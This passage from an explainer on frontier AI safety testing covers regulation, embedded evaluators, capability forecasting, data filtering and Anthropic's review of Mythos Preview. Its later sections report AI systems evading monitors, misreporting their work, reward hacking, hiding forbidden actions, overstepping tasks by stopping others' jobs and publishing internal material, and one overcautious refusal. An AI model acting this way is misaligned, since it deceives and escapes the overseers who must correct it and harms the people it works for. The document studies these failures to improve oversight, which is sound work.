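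Charnock and colleagues suggest the first level for minor updates and the third for models far more capable than their predecessors. Deeper access should raise a test's sensitivity, so that testers miss fewer dangerous abilities. It also gives testers more to leak or misuse, and takes up the developer's staff time.

The United States government has faced similar bargaining over how much time to allow for review. According to Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*, a 2026 executive order asked some companies to submit their most powerful models for voluntary government review 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry reportedly wanted as few as 14.

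Even 90 days would be late to find a pretraining fault, because fixing it may mean discarding most of the company's work. A tester who depends on the company's goodwill is in a weak position to ask for that. Some evaluators, including Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, want outsiders to test models during training.

### What a regulator would need

Drug companies cannot sell a new drug until a regulator approves it. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) asked whether the same system, which they call *approval regulation*, could work for frontier AI. The regulator requires tests and can use the results to block the product. Because it can refuse approval, companies test carefully and the regulator can insist on good methods. A company that plans to submit more products also has a reason to protect its reputation with the regulator.

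Someone has to be responsible for the test results. In drug regulation this is the *sponsor*, the company that prepares and submits the evidence, even if another company discovered the drug. Carpenter and Ezell list other conditions that make drug regulation work, and frontier AI meets few of them well.

| Condition | In drug development | In frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A molecule | A model that people can retrain or connect to new tools |
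| Known companies | Registered sponsors | A few known developers, but many others who adapt and deploy their models |
| Tests that measure the risk | Decades of data on problems such as liver damage | Few established measures of catastrophic risk |
| Tests the regulator can see | Registered trials with outside experts | Mostly private tests with uneven records |
| Development the regulator can see | Hard to sell a drug unnoticed | Large training runs may be visible through their use of computing, but smaller changes may not be |

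The drug industry is easier to supervise because it has relatively few companies, and because doctors prescribe its drugs and insurers pay for them. It is unclear whether AI will develop similar conditions. A handful of companies may continue to dominate because training costs so much, or cheaper methods may bring in many smaller ones.

Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and poor risk measurement the greatest obstacles. A drug regulator can count how many of several thousand patients developed liver damage, but an AI regulator would have to judge the chance of events that may never have happened. They add that testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, regulators' stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

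Drug regulators also don't always get the tests they ask for. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised (31%). A company has much less reason to finish these studies quickly once it is allowed to sell the drug.

They argue that a failed drug can sit on a shelf without much danger, whereas someone could steal a dangerous model even if its developer has decided not to release it. A regulator might therefore need to approve a large training run, or certain kinds of post-training, before it starts. A developer that was refused approval at that stage could still save most of its money, but the regulator would have to judge a model that does not exist yet, using evidence from smaller ones.

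Carpenter and Ezell do not think these problems rule out approval regulation. American drug law developed over decades. The 1906 law let the government inspect and remove drugs but gave it no power to approve them before sale. That review began in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. Lighter rules for AI, such as reporting requirements, could help regulators learn what to measure, but the first catastrophe could happen before they have learned it.

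### Evaluators inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes that independent evaluators work in the developer's offices with much the same access as its own safety staff. They could examine unreleased models, test the company's monitoring, read incident records and question employees.

In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. For example, changing a single software setting made the system mislabel an agent's activity, so monitors were much less likely to check it. METR thought this flaw would have been very hard to notice without inside knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

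In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, instead of the planned two, investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The investigators could not question the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues argue that such visits should become permanent. The main alternatives all leave gaps:

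- If the developer decides when to invite evaluators, it can choose moments when it expects good results.
- If visits follow a fixed schedule, the developer can prepare for them, and a dangerous change may come just after one ends.
- If a particular event triggers a visit, such as a jump in capability, the evaluators depend on the developer to tell them about it.
- If visits are unannounced, the evaluators are more likely to see normal practice, but arranging security and access at short notice is difficult.

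Permanent evaluators could test checkpoints while training continued, without delaying the release, and would already know the company's systems when something went wrong. Other industries have similar arrangements. The American nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and a slaughterhouse may not process animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present.

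An important weakness of the AI version is that an embedded evaluator can stay only as long as the developer agrees, whereas government inspectors in those industries have legal powers. Charnock and colleagues recommend public reports at least every three months. The evaluators would control the text, and the company could remove only sensitive information. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government agency. They also mention that a contract could let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. This might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but it would let the company suppress the findings that the public most needs.

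Evaluators would also see valuable trade secrets, so the paper suggests vetting them and making them wait before joining a competitor. After months in the same office, they might become too friendly with the people they are assessing. Colleagues who work elsewhere could review their findings to reduce that risk. And as long as assessments are voluntary, a company that lets evaluators in takes on legal and reputational risks that a more secretive competitor avoids.

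The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has promised them continuing access.

### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

In September 2026, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that included outside audits. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the deadlines set in December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety, and would announce how they will introduce controls to keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, they are to set minimum internal standards for these controls, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

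This brings in outsiders and gives directors a reason to read their findings. But the companies hire the auditors, and the deadlines are calendar dates that aren't linked to stages in a model's development. None of the accord's milestones that Reuters lists is a gate in the sense used earlier, because none would require a company to wait for an audit before it trains a model further or lets its staff use it.

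In a September letter to the Senate, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), more than a dozen advocacy groups argued that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow. They wanted the government to set binding standards and require independent audits. However, according to UA.News' *President Trump’s task force to commission report on AI risks*, the administration's AI task force did not discuss new laws or regulations at its first meeting.

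Congress has three major proposals before it, none of which is law. As Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who would do the testing and when a company would have to wait:

- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. It comes closest to the drug system.
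- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive. The version introduced in July would have licensed independent organisations to assess companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), and let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Trahan has since revised it.
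- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

An approval rule that applied only at release would let the developer train a dangerous model and use it internally for months. Government evaluators inside the company could find the danger much sooner, and because the government would employ them, the developer could not dismiss them for an unwelcome result. They would still need a quick way to get an order stopping the project. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed the draft soon, developers could train and release several more models first.

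## Controlled experiments: what early versions of a model reveal

An early safety test can justify changing or stopping a training run only if its result predicts how the finished model will behave. Researchers can check this by training their own models and testing them both early in training and at the end. The results differ for capability, misuse and toxicity, and nearly all come from models far smaller than frontier ones.

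### Forecasting capability

To forecast what a large model will be able to do, a developer usually trains several smaller ones, plots their scores against the computing spent on each, and extends the curve. One simple curve is

−ln(score) = k / C^α

The score is the share of tasks a model solves, C is the amount of computing used to train it, and k and α are numbers chosen to fit the smaller models.

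Suppose that models trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute solve 5%, 22% and 47% of a set of tasks. Then −ln(score) is about 3, 1.5 and 0.75, halving with each tenfold increase in compute, so k is 3 and α is about 0.3. At 1,000 units, −ln(score) should halve again to 0.375, a score of 69%.

OpenAI made a forecast of this kind for GPT-4 in 2023. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) recounts that the company predicted the model's average result on a set of programming problems from models that used up to 1,000 times less computing. The average improved smoothly, but larger models did worse on some individual problems.

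The amount of computing is an imperfect predictor of a model's ability, because some developers get more ability out of the same amount. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues proposed using a general ability score instead, inferred from many public models' results on standard benchmarks. The forecaster first estimates how ability rises with computing, then how the score on a particular task rises with ability. A third option is the model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen.

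Later tests of such forecasts have been mixed. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had used the formula

score = a × e^(cx) + b,

where x is based on the loss and a, b and c are fitted numbers. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) followed the formula closely. On the rest, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse as models improved, changed direction, or jumped suddenly.

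The shape of the curve also depended on details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose smoothly in one study but not in another that offered fewer answer choices. In a different case, the trend disappeared because the models covered too narrow a range of ability. Lourie and colleagues drew on only two research projects. They expect that better methods may solve some of these problems.

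*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method, a neural network trained on the records of published checkpoints so that it could learn many shapes of curve. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. A safety team would still want to know the largest errors, since the average can be low even if the method badly underestimates one skill.

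A forecast of a large model's results is less reliable when it is based on much smaller models. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) set aside the model trained with the most compute in a series and tried to predict its result from the others. On the benchmark it used, the forecasts were useful if they included models trained with at least about 1% of the target's compute, and unreliable otherwise. By that standard, a developer planning a $100 million run would need at least one test model that cost about $1 million. A checkpoint taken 1% of the way through the run would have used the same amount of compute, but a large model that early in training may not fall on the same curve as a small one that has finished.

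### Abilities that appear late

Some abilities are close to zero in every small model and then appear abruptly. This can happen when a task has many steps. Suppose a cyberattack needs 20 successful steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time will complete fewer than one attack in 1,000. At 90% per step it will complete 12% of them, and at 99%, 82%. A developer who counted only completed attacks would see almost nothing for most of training, followed by a sudden rise.

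Scoring each step separately would give an earlier warning. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a related method, which runs a model once over an expert's solution instead of asking it to write one. The resulting measurements could rank models on hard science and programming tasks, including models that the researchers had not used to develop the method. But a ranking shows only which models are likely to do better, not whether any will pass a danger threshold. And Lourie and colleagues note that some abilities appear suddenly whatever measure a tester chooses.

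Post-training adds more uncertainty. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that models with similar amounts of pretraining can end up with very different abilities, because post-training often brings out skills that were already there. It therefore forecasts a level close to the best result anyone has obtained from a given amount of pretraining. This suits a capability screen better than an average does, because the developer's main worry is underestimating the model.

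Fine-tuning can also change how much a tester should trust a base model's probabilities. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) measured how closely models' confidence matched their performance, before and after fine-tuning, for nine mixtures of training data. For commonsense questions, the correlation between the two stages was 0.73 in models with 240 million parameters and 0.54 in models with 1 billion. For questions about whether one sentence follows from another, it was about −0.4 at both sizes, so mixtures that gave a closer match before fine-tuning tended to give a poorer one afterwards. With just nine mixtures, though, only the 0.73 correlation would be unlikely to arise by chance.

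Early capability results therefore predict later ones fairly well for broad skills that improve steadily, if the developer doesn't extrapolate too far. A high early score on dangerous knowledge deserves attention, but a low one is weak evidence of safety, especially for long tasks that the model cannot yet finish. This weakness corresponds to low sensitivity in the earlier formula for a screen's value.

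### Screening the training data

A developer can screen for dangerous material before any model exists, as with the filter described earlier that O'Brien and colleagues built. If the screening works, it prevents a capability that the developer would otherwise have to detect and remove later.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied how the effect of filtering changes with model size. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the missing parts of protein sequences, and compared those trained with and without viral proteins.

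One test measured how well the models' predictions of mutations' effects on proteins correlated with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model size to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models but only 0.071 for the filtered ones. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 for both groups, so the filter did little damage there.

On this test, the filter made a statistically significant difference only at the two largest model sizes. A developer who tried it on a small pilot model might have concluded that it did not work. Maiwald and colleagues cite two studies of ordinary language models, with up to 1.8 billion and 5 billion parameters, in which filtering also had more effect on larger models.

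The average hid large differences between viruses. In the 3-billion-parameter model, most of the performance loss came from retroviruses, while predictions for the influenza family hardly changed. A developer who checked only the overall score could think the filter had removed knowledge that the model still had.

Further training on the removed proteins restored the largest model's lost ability to the unfiltered model's level for $47–79 of computing. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing O'Brien and colleagues' filtering in a 6.9-billion-parameter language model would cost less than $100. An attacker would still need suitable data and some skill, but a developer who plans to publish a model's weights cannot rely on data filtering alone.

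Filters remove some useful text and miss some harmful text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens because harmful passages often appear in otherwise useful documents, so removing whole documents discards too much. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes labelling so much text accurately as the main difficulty. It discusses an alternative called *knowledge localisation*, which steers harmful knowledge into a small set of the model's weights during training so that the developer can delete those weights afterwards. In one study it cites, this worked even when the labels identified only half of the harmful examples.

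The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that filtering training data seems to limit broad areas of knowledge better than it limits narrow behaviours. A developer can remove most virology papers, but no comparable set of documents teaches a model to flatter or deceive.

### Moonshot's hacking test

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported a result from a much larger model. Its Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, and the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with far more post-training. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company found hacking material in its reinforcement learning tasks and in its mid-training data, which a model sees between pretraining and post-training. The company removed this material but kept general coding.

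*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores on Moonshot's in-house test of the ability to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking material removed | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking material kept | 90.5% |

The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot wanted to avoid publishing weights that would push the limits of hacking ability. The removal put K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's model instead of above it, but lowered its score by only 9.5 points, about a sixth of the 57.2 points it would otherwise have gained over K3. The remaining gain probably came from general coding practice, or from knowledge acquired in K3's pretraining that the extra training brought out.

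Moonshot could measure the effect of removing the hacking material because it had also trained a version with the material left in. Someone who looked only at the training data might have expected the removal to make the model much worse at hacking than it did. Few developers would want to pay to train a second full-size model every time, but they can always test the finished model, and this result suggests that they need to.

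Developers can also screen training data by forecasting its effect on a model's behaviour. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) tried this with the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B, which gave unsafe answers 40.75% of the time before fine-tuning. The method predicted that fine-tuning on a set of harmless instructions would raise the rate to 52.10%, but it rose only to 44.85%. For a similar set that included discussions of safety, the forecast was 47.25% and the result was 41.85%. The forecasts ranked the two datasets correctly but greatly overestimated both increases, so a developer could use them to choose between datasets but not to estimate how often the trained model would misbehave.

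### When to begin safety training

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* examined how early a developer should add safety material to pretraining. The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. They added the safety material from the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Until then, they trained each model only on text that had passed a safety screen.

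The material included harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger, and harmful requests paired with refusals. In some versions, the researchers also scattered a special marker through unsafe text. A model trained with the marker can use SafeBeam, in which it writes ten possible continuations at once and repeatedly drops the half most likely to lead to the marker.

The researchers tested each model at the three points described earlier, the last of which came after brief training on school maths problems. They tested the instruction-trained models with HarmBench and three similar sets of harmful requests. The table shows which starting points gave the safest models.

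| Time of the test | Ordinary text generation | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After maths training | 20% | 0% |

The base models that never received the safety material were the least safe under ordinary generation, even though they had trained only on screened text. Earlier work cited in the paper suggests this may be because a model that has never seen harmful content doesn't understand it well enough to refuse it. Training on a clean dataset therefore doesn't prove that a model is safe.

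The clearest differences appeared after the maths training. Starting at 60% had been among the best choices in the earlier tests, but starting at 20% now gave the safest results under ordinary generation. A developer who tested only the base models would have identified the worst option, but could have chosen a late start without knowing that its benefits would not last as well.

Early safety training caused few extra refusals of harmless requests. With ordinary generation, models that started earlier were slightly more willing to answer these requests. With SafeBeam they were slightly less willing, but the answers they gave were more helpful. The researchers also attacked the models with text strings that a program had optimised to break down refusals. The starting point made no noticeable difference to resistance under ordinary generation, but with SafeBeam the models that started at 20%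 or 60% resisted best.

The experiment has important limits. Models that started seeing safety material earlier also saw more of it in total, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity. The tests covered general harms, and the researchers say biological weapons and hacking would probably need extra work. The models were also small; Kimi K3 has more than 1,700 times as many parameters.

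The experiment varied when safety training began, but every test took place after pretraining had finished, so the results cannot show whether a test at the 20% mark would have predicted the final model's behaviour. Researchers could find out with little extra compute by saving checkpoints during pretraining and testing them. Training each model took roughly 5,000 chip-hours, whereas the tests took less than an hour on a single chip.

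Still, the findings strengthen the case for early tests, because they suggest that a developer who finds a problem partway through pretraining has time to fix it. Adding safety material after 20% of training worked well in all three tests. But these models had trained only on screened text until then. A checkpoint that fails a misuse test may have trained on much unsafe text, so the repair might work less well on it.

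### Refusals that later training removes

Other experiments confirm that a test on a base model can detect the effect of safety data. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added regular reflections on safety to the pretraining text. Attempts to get harmful completions succeeded 9.89% of the time on an ordinary base model, 2.92% on one trained with the reflections, and 1.01% on one trained with a variant of the method. The same paper shows why a misuse screen should include harmless requests. SafeLM, an earlier safety-trained model, refused to describe a trip to Japan in the style of Shakespeare on the grounds that the style was inappropriate.

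Early signs are sometimes misleading. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied how much text about well-behaved or badly behaved AI its models saw, then gave them all the same post-training. Even after this, when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with extra text about good behaviour chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unfiltered text. But the model with extra text about bad behaviour also ended up less misaligned than the models without it. A developer who had rejected that model because of its training data would have discarded one of the better options.

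Even two models that look equally safe after instruction training can respond differently to the next stage of training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained model with 1 billion parameters and gave each a different final 500 million tokens of pretraining. All six then went through the same instruction training, which included examples of refusals. Afterwards, their scores on refusals, general ability and following instructions were within about one point of each other.

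The researchers then trained the copies on 60,000 pairs of better and worse answers to ordinary requests. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy whose pretraining ended with general web text, and by 24.0 points in the copy whose pretraining ended with harmful scenarios and critiques of unsafe answers. The gap was widest on a set of requests called XSTest, where the first copy lost 51.9 points and the second lost 35.7. The same safety text gave no such protection when other text came after it.

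The difference also appeared with reinforcement learning on a maths task and in a second family of models. It almost vanished when the starting model had already seen about 4 trillion tokens, because 500 million more were then a tiny share of its training. A frontier developer might therefore need far more safety text at the end to get the same protection. The large loss of refusals in both copies is more worrying for testers, because the extra training was routine and a test just before it would have missed the problem.

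Larger models can lose good behaviour in the same way. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) took two versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to behave well and trained them further on harmless data. Both drifted back towards the original model's misbehaviour, while their scores on science questions recovered. The version that had also been trained on documents about the desired behaviour before its fine-tuning was more resistant. This was a single run, but it is a useful check on the experiments on smaller models.

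An early misuse test can therefore help a developer compare training recipes, at least when the differences are large. But even harmless training can change how often a model refuses by tens of percentage points, so the test poorly predicts the released model's refusal rate, and a pass is no longer informative after the next round of training.

### Toxic output

There is less evidence on toxicity, and some of it conflicts. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues found that models with about 100 million parameters produced less toxic output when human preferences were built into pretraining than when they were added during fine-tuning. This suggests dealing with toxicity early.

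*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) trained models with about 1 billion parameters on different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. According to the summary in *Alignment Pretraining*, extra exposure to undesirable behaviour early in training can make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training. If so, a base model that scores badly on toxicity could become a less toxic assistant than one that scores well.

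A capability screen would not have picked out the models with more toxic training data. On a broad knowledge test, the score was 31.2% with no toxic text in the training data and 32.8% when toxic text made up 20% of it. Developers who want to know about toxicity have to test for it directly.

Later training can also make a non-toxic model produce toxic answers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) measured the toxicity of GPT-4o-mini's answers to harmful requests it did not refuse, after each pass through the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning on Dolly, a general set of instructions and answers, the model produced a death threat and a sexual insult, neither of which the researchers had seen from the original model. Open models showed a similar pattern.

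A misuse screen that counts refusals could miss an increase in abusive answers. Suppose a model refuses 950 of 1,000 harmful requests, and 2% of its other 50 answers are abusive. If fine-tuning raises that share to 20%, the number of abusive answers goes from one to ten while the refusal rate stays at 95%.

Early toxicity scores may still be useful for comparing datasets, but these studies give little reason to trust them as forecasts. The models with known sizes had about 1 billion parameters or fewer, and OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o-mini. A toxicity screen costs so little that a developer can repeat it after every round of post-training, when the model is close to the version people will use.

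## Company documents and laws: when frontier models are tested

A pass on a safety test goes out of date as training continues, so a developer needs a rule for when to test again. The first rules that AI companies published were based on *effective compute*, the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. Doubling both the computing and the efficiency of training therefore quadruples effective compute. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 required new tests each time a model's effective compute grew fourfold, even in the middle of a training run. OpenAI's draft policy of December 2023 set the threshold at a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase.

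Suppose a company has tested a model with 1 unit of effective compute and is now training one with 16. A twofold rule would require tests at 2, 4, 8 and 16 units, the first an eighth of the way through the run. A fourfold rule would require tests at 4 and 16. A sixfold rule would require only one, at 6 units, so the finished model would be tested only if other rules required it.

Under computing-based rules like these, tests fell due without anyone having to judge whether a model seemed dangerous, and staff could predict when they would happen. But the amount of computing is a poor guide to how much post-training improves a model, because a short period of reinforcement learning can improve it a great deal. Anthropic and Google DeepMind tried to address this by also calling for tests after every three months of post-training improvements.

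### What replaced the multiples

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties tests to deployment instead. OpenAI explained that advances in reasoning could now bring out new abilities with less training than before. It was also releasing better models more often and needed tests that could keep up.

The framework covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, and any agent that substantially advances what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's staff will use it. A major change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, can also warrant a new assessment. During development, OpenAI selects a checkpoint to test if its forecasts suggest the model could pose a severe risk before release. This saves effort, but the early test then depends on a forecast, and forecasts are least reliable for abilities that appear late in training.

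By September 2025, Google DeepMind's framework no longer gave a multiple either. It relied on early-warning tests, meant to show when a model is nearing a *Critical Capability Level*, the company's term for an ability that could lead to severe harm. If a model has reached such a level, the company reviews the case for its safety before an external launch. The framework extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

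Anthropic kept a fixed schedule for longer, then adopted a new version of its policy in February 2026. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced that April, describes how the new version works. The company publishes regular Risk Reports on all its models together, and a system card with each major release. If a newly released model is "significantly more capable" than those in the last Risk Report, Anthropic must publish an explanation of how the new model changes that report's analysis. An executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgement.

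Anthropic's first two Risk Reports came out in February and August 2026. The second was 186 pages long and covered February to July (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). It also covered two internal models, one of which Anthropic did not expect to use widely even inside the company (thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*). A periodic report can therefore cover models that a rule that applies only at release would miss. But six months is a long gap at the current pace of development. Mythos Preview went from its first wide internal use to its public announcement in six weeks.

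### How many developers fix a schedule

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the written policies of 12 developers with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each policy on 65 criteria, including how often the developer promised to test its models.

Seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for testing frequency. Anthropic scored 100% because its policy set testing intervals in both time and computing power, but it replaced that policy two months after the assessment. Naver, a South Korean technology company, scored 90% for promising tests every three months or whenever performance grew sixfold.

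Most of the developers also failed to explain how post-training improvements would affect their assessments. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest on this, at 50% each.

A promise to test is worth less without a promise to act on the result. Many developers have trigger points of some kind, but few firmly commit to stopping when they reach them. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 developers on whether they clearly commit to halting development when safeguards prove inadequate. Eight scored 25% or less, and none scored more than 50%. OpenAI was among the best because it says it will stop development at certain levels of danger. xAI said only that it might temporarily shut a system down, and only if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

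These scores measure what companies have written down. A company could test its models every week without promising to, or promise weekly tests and not run them. Outsiders have to rely mostly on a company's own reports to learn what it actually does. The report on Mythos Preview gives an unusually full account of timing.

### Snapshots of Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview was Anthropic's most capable model when the company announced it in April 2026. It could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided against a general release and gave the model to a small number of partners for defensive security work. It made this decision because of what testers had learned about the model's hacking ability, not because its safety policy required it.

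Anthropic ran automated tests of chemical and biological knowledge and skills on several snapshots, including a helpful-only version, and reported the highest score that any version achieved on each test. Reporting the highest score tends to overstate ability slightly. Suppose five snapshots each have a true accuracy of 60%. If each took a separate 100-question test, the best score would average about 66% through luck alone. For dangerous capabilities, this error is a cautious one because it makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

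Expert red-teaming and human uplift studies took longer, so Anthropic could not wait for the final model. It ran them on one earlier helpful-only snapshot, which it chose using the automated results and its staff's knowledge of how the snapshots differed. It then compared the snapshot's automated scores with the released model's and concluded that the snapshot was about as capable in the ways that mattered for risk.

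Anthropic used the automated tests both to measure the model and to justify applying the results of slow studies of one version to another. In one of these studies, people with biology doctorates used an earlier version of the model to plan a catastrophic scenario, and every plan had critical flaws. Anthropic relied on the automated scores for confidence that the final model would not have done much better.

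This inference is only as reliable as the automated tests. Anthropic reports that the model saturated many of its most concrete tests, so two snapshots with matching scores may still differ. The experts also thought the model's main weaknesses were in judgement, because it made plans too complicated and was poor at telling feasible ideas from infeasible ones. A later snapshot could have better judgement without scoring much higher on tests of knowledge. Anthropic reduced the risk of missing such a change by including long tasks with tools among its automated tests, but a short repeat of the expert study on the final model would be a better check.

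The version that experts test can also be more capable than the one released. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, reports that in November 2026 METR tested an early version of the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released. Testing a more capable version is safer than testing a less capable one, but it could lead a developer to add safeguards that the released model does not need.

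### A day of tests before internal use

Anthropic previously let staff use a model snapshot as soon as capability and safety tests during training suggested it was ready. Early results for Mythos Preview showed such large capability gains that the company worried about damage to its own systems. So, for the first time, it held a model back from wide internal use for a 24-hour review.

During those 24 hours, only a small group could use the model, and Anthropic kept it out of internal tools such as Claude Code, where it could have acted on the company's systems. Staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen light assessments side by side. They included:

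- an automated audit, in which another AI system put the model in many situations and looked for bad behaviour
- the same kind of test on an altered version, in which researchers had suppressed the model's awareness that it might be in a test
- measurements of how well the model could evade safeguards, and of how much it could work out without writing its reasoning down
- checks for *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous capability
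- a week of real prompts from staff, which the researchers replayed to see what the new model would do
- a review of the model's recent behaviour in reinforcement learning
- attempts by security specialists to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys

The team combined the results into one recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before lifting the block. Running the tests at the same time made sense because staff were waiting to use the model.

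The review found no evidence that the model was pursuing harmful goals of its own. The model refused to help steal weights or keys, even under pressure, and in one case it told the user about a malicious instruction instead of following it. But the team also found that the model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden task without a monitor noticing. It sometimes misrepresented its work, for example by reporting steps it had not carried out or submitting mathematical proofs it knew to be wrong. The team recommended going ahead with wide internal use, which began on 24 February.

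### What the review missed

Over the following weeks, Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents inside the company, nearly all with early versions of the model. One version was asked to stop a single evaluation job and also stopped similar jobs belonging to every other user. Another published internal technical material on a public website. In fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, early versions did something they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide it.

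Anthropic acknowledged that it had not known how risky these versions were when it first let staff use them, and that the review had missed the most worrying behaviour. One reason was that the automated audit was poor at imitating very long working sessions, where much of the trouble occurred. Another was that, for safety, the company had let only a small group use the model, so the model was given fewer kinds of task than it would be in normal use. The 24-hour limit also encouraged testers to look for the most blatant failures.

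Testers could also miss rare misbehavior. If a model behaves badly in one of every 100,000 sessions, testers who examine 10,000 sessions in a day would have less than a 10% chance of seeing even one case. With 100,000 sessions the chance would rise to 63%, and they would need about 300,000 to reach 95%. These figures assume that the test sessions resemble real ones. If the model misbehaves only in long sessions with access to company systems, testers might run a million short conversations without seeing a single case.

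Tests during training had given some warning. Anthropic had seen the model exploit loopholes in its training tasks (*reward hacking*), but could not tell how this would carry over to real work. It had also run the automated audit regularly throughout training. Running it more often would have helped little, because the audit could not reproduce the conditions that brought out the worst behaviour.

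Anthropic's list of improvements included practising the whole procedure on an even earlier snapshot, so that technical faults would not use up part of the 24 hours. It also planned more tests inside the software that staff use. These changes could improve a later review considerably, but a one-day test would still be weak evidence about rare behaviour. To get stronger evidence, a company has to give people access to the model gradually and watch it closely, ideally while limiting the damage it can do.

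Anthropic still thought the review worthwhile. It took a day, and a model that readily helped steal its own weights would probably have failed it. Treating a pass as permission for unrestricted use would be a mistake.

Late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found oversights in its testing process that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities and rely too much on the model's written reasoning to monitor it. The company said it was not confident it had found all such problems. A separate incident during development may also have affected how the model used its reasoning. Anthropic removed some sensitive passages from its public assessment of the model's alignment risk but let an internal Stress-Testing Team read them.

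According to ai.rud.is, the August Risk Report revealed that one of the company's classifiers had a gap that went unnoticed for 11 months. Developers therefore need to check their tests as well as their models. One way is to plant a known failure, such as a snapshot trained to misbehave, and see whether the usual procedure finds it.

### Whether later models had the same review

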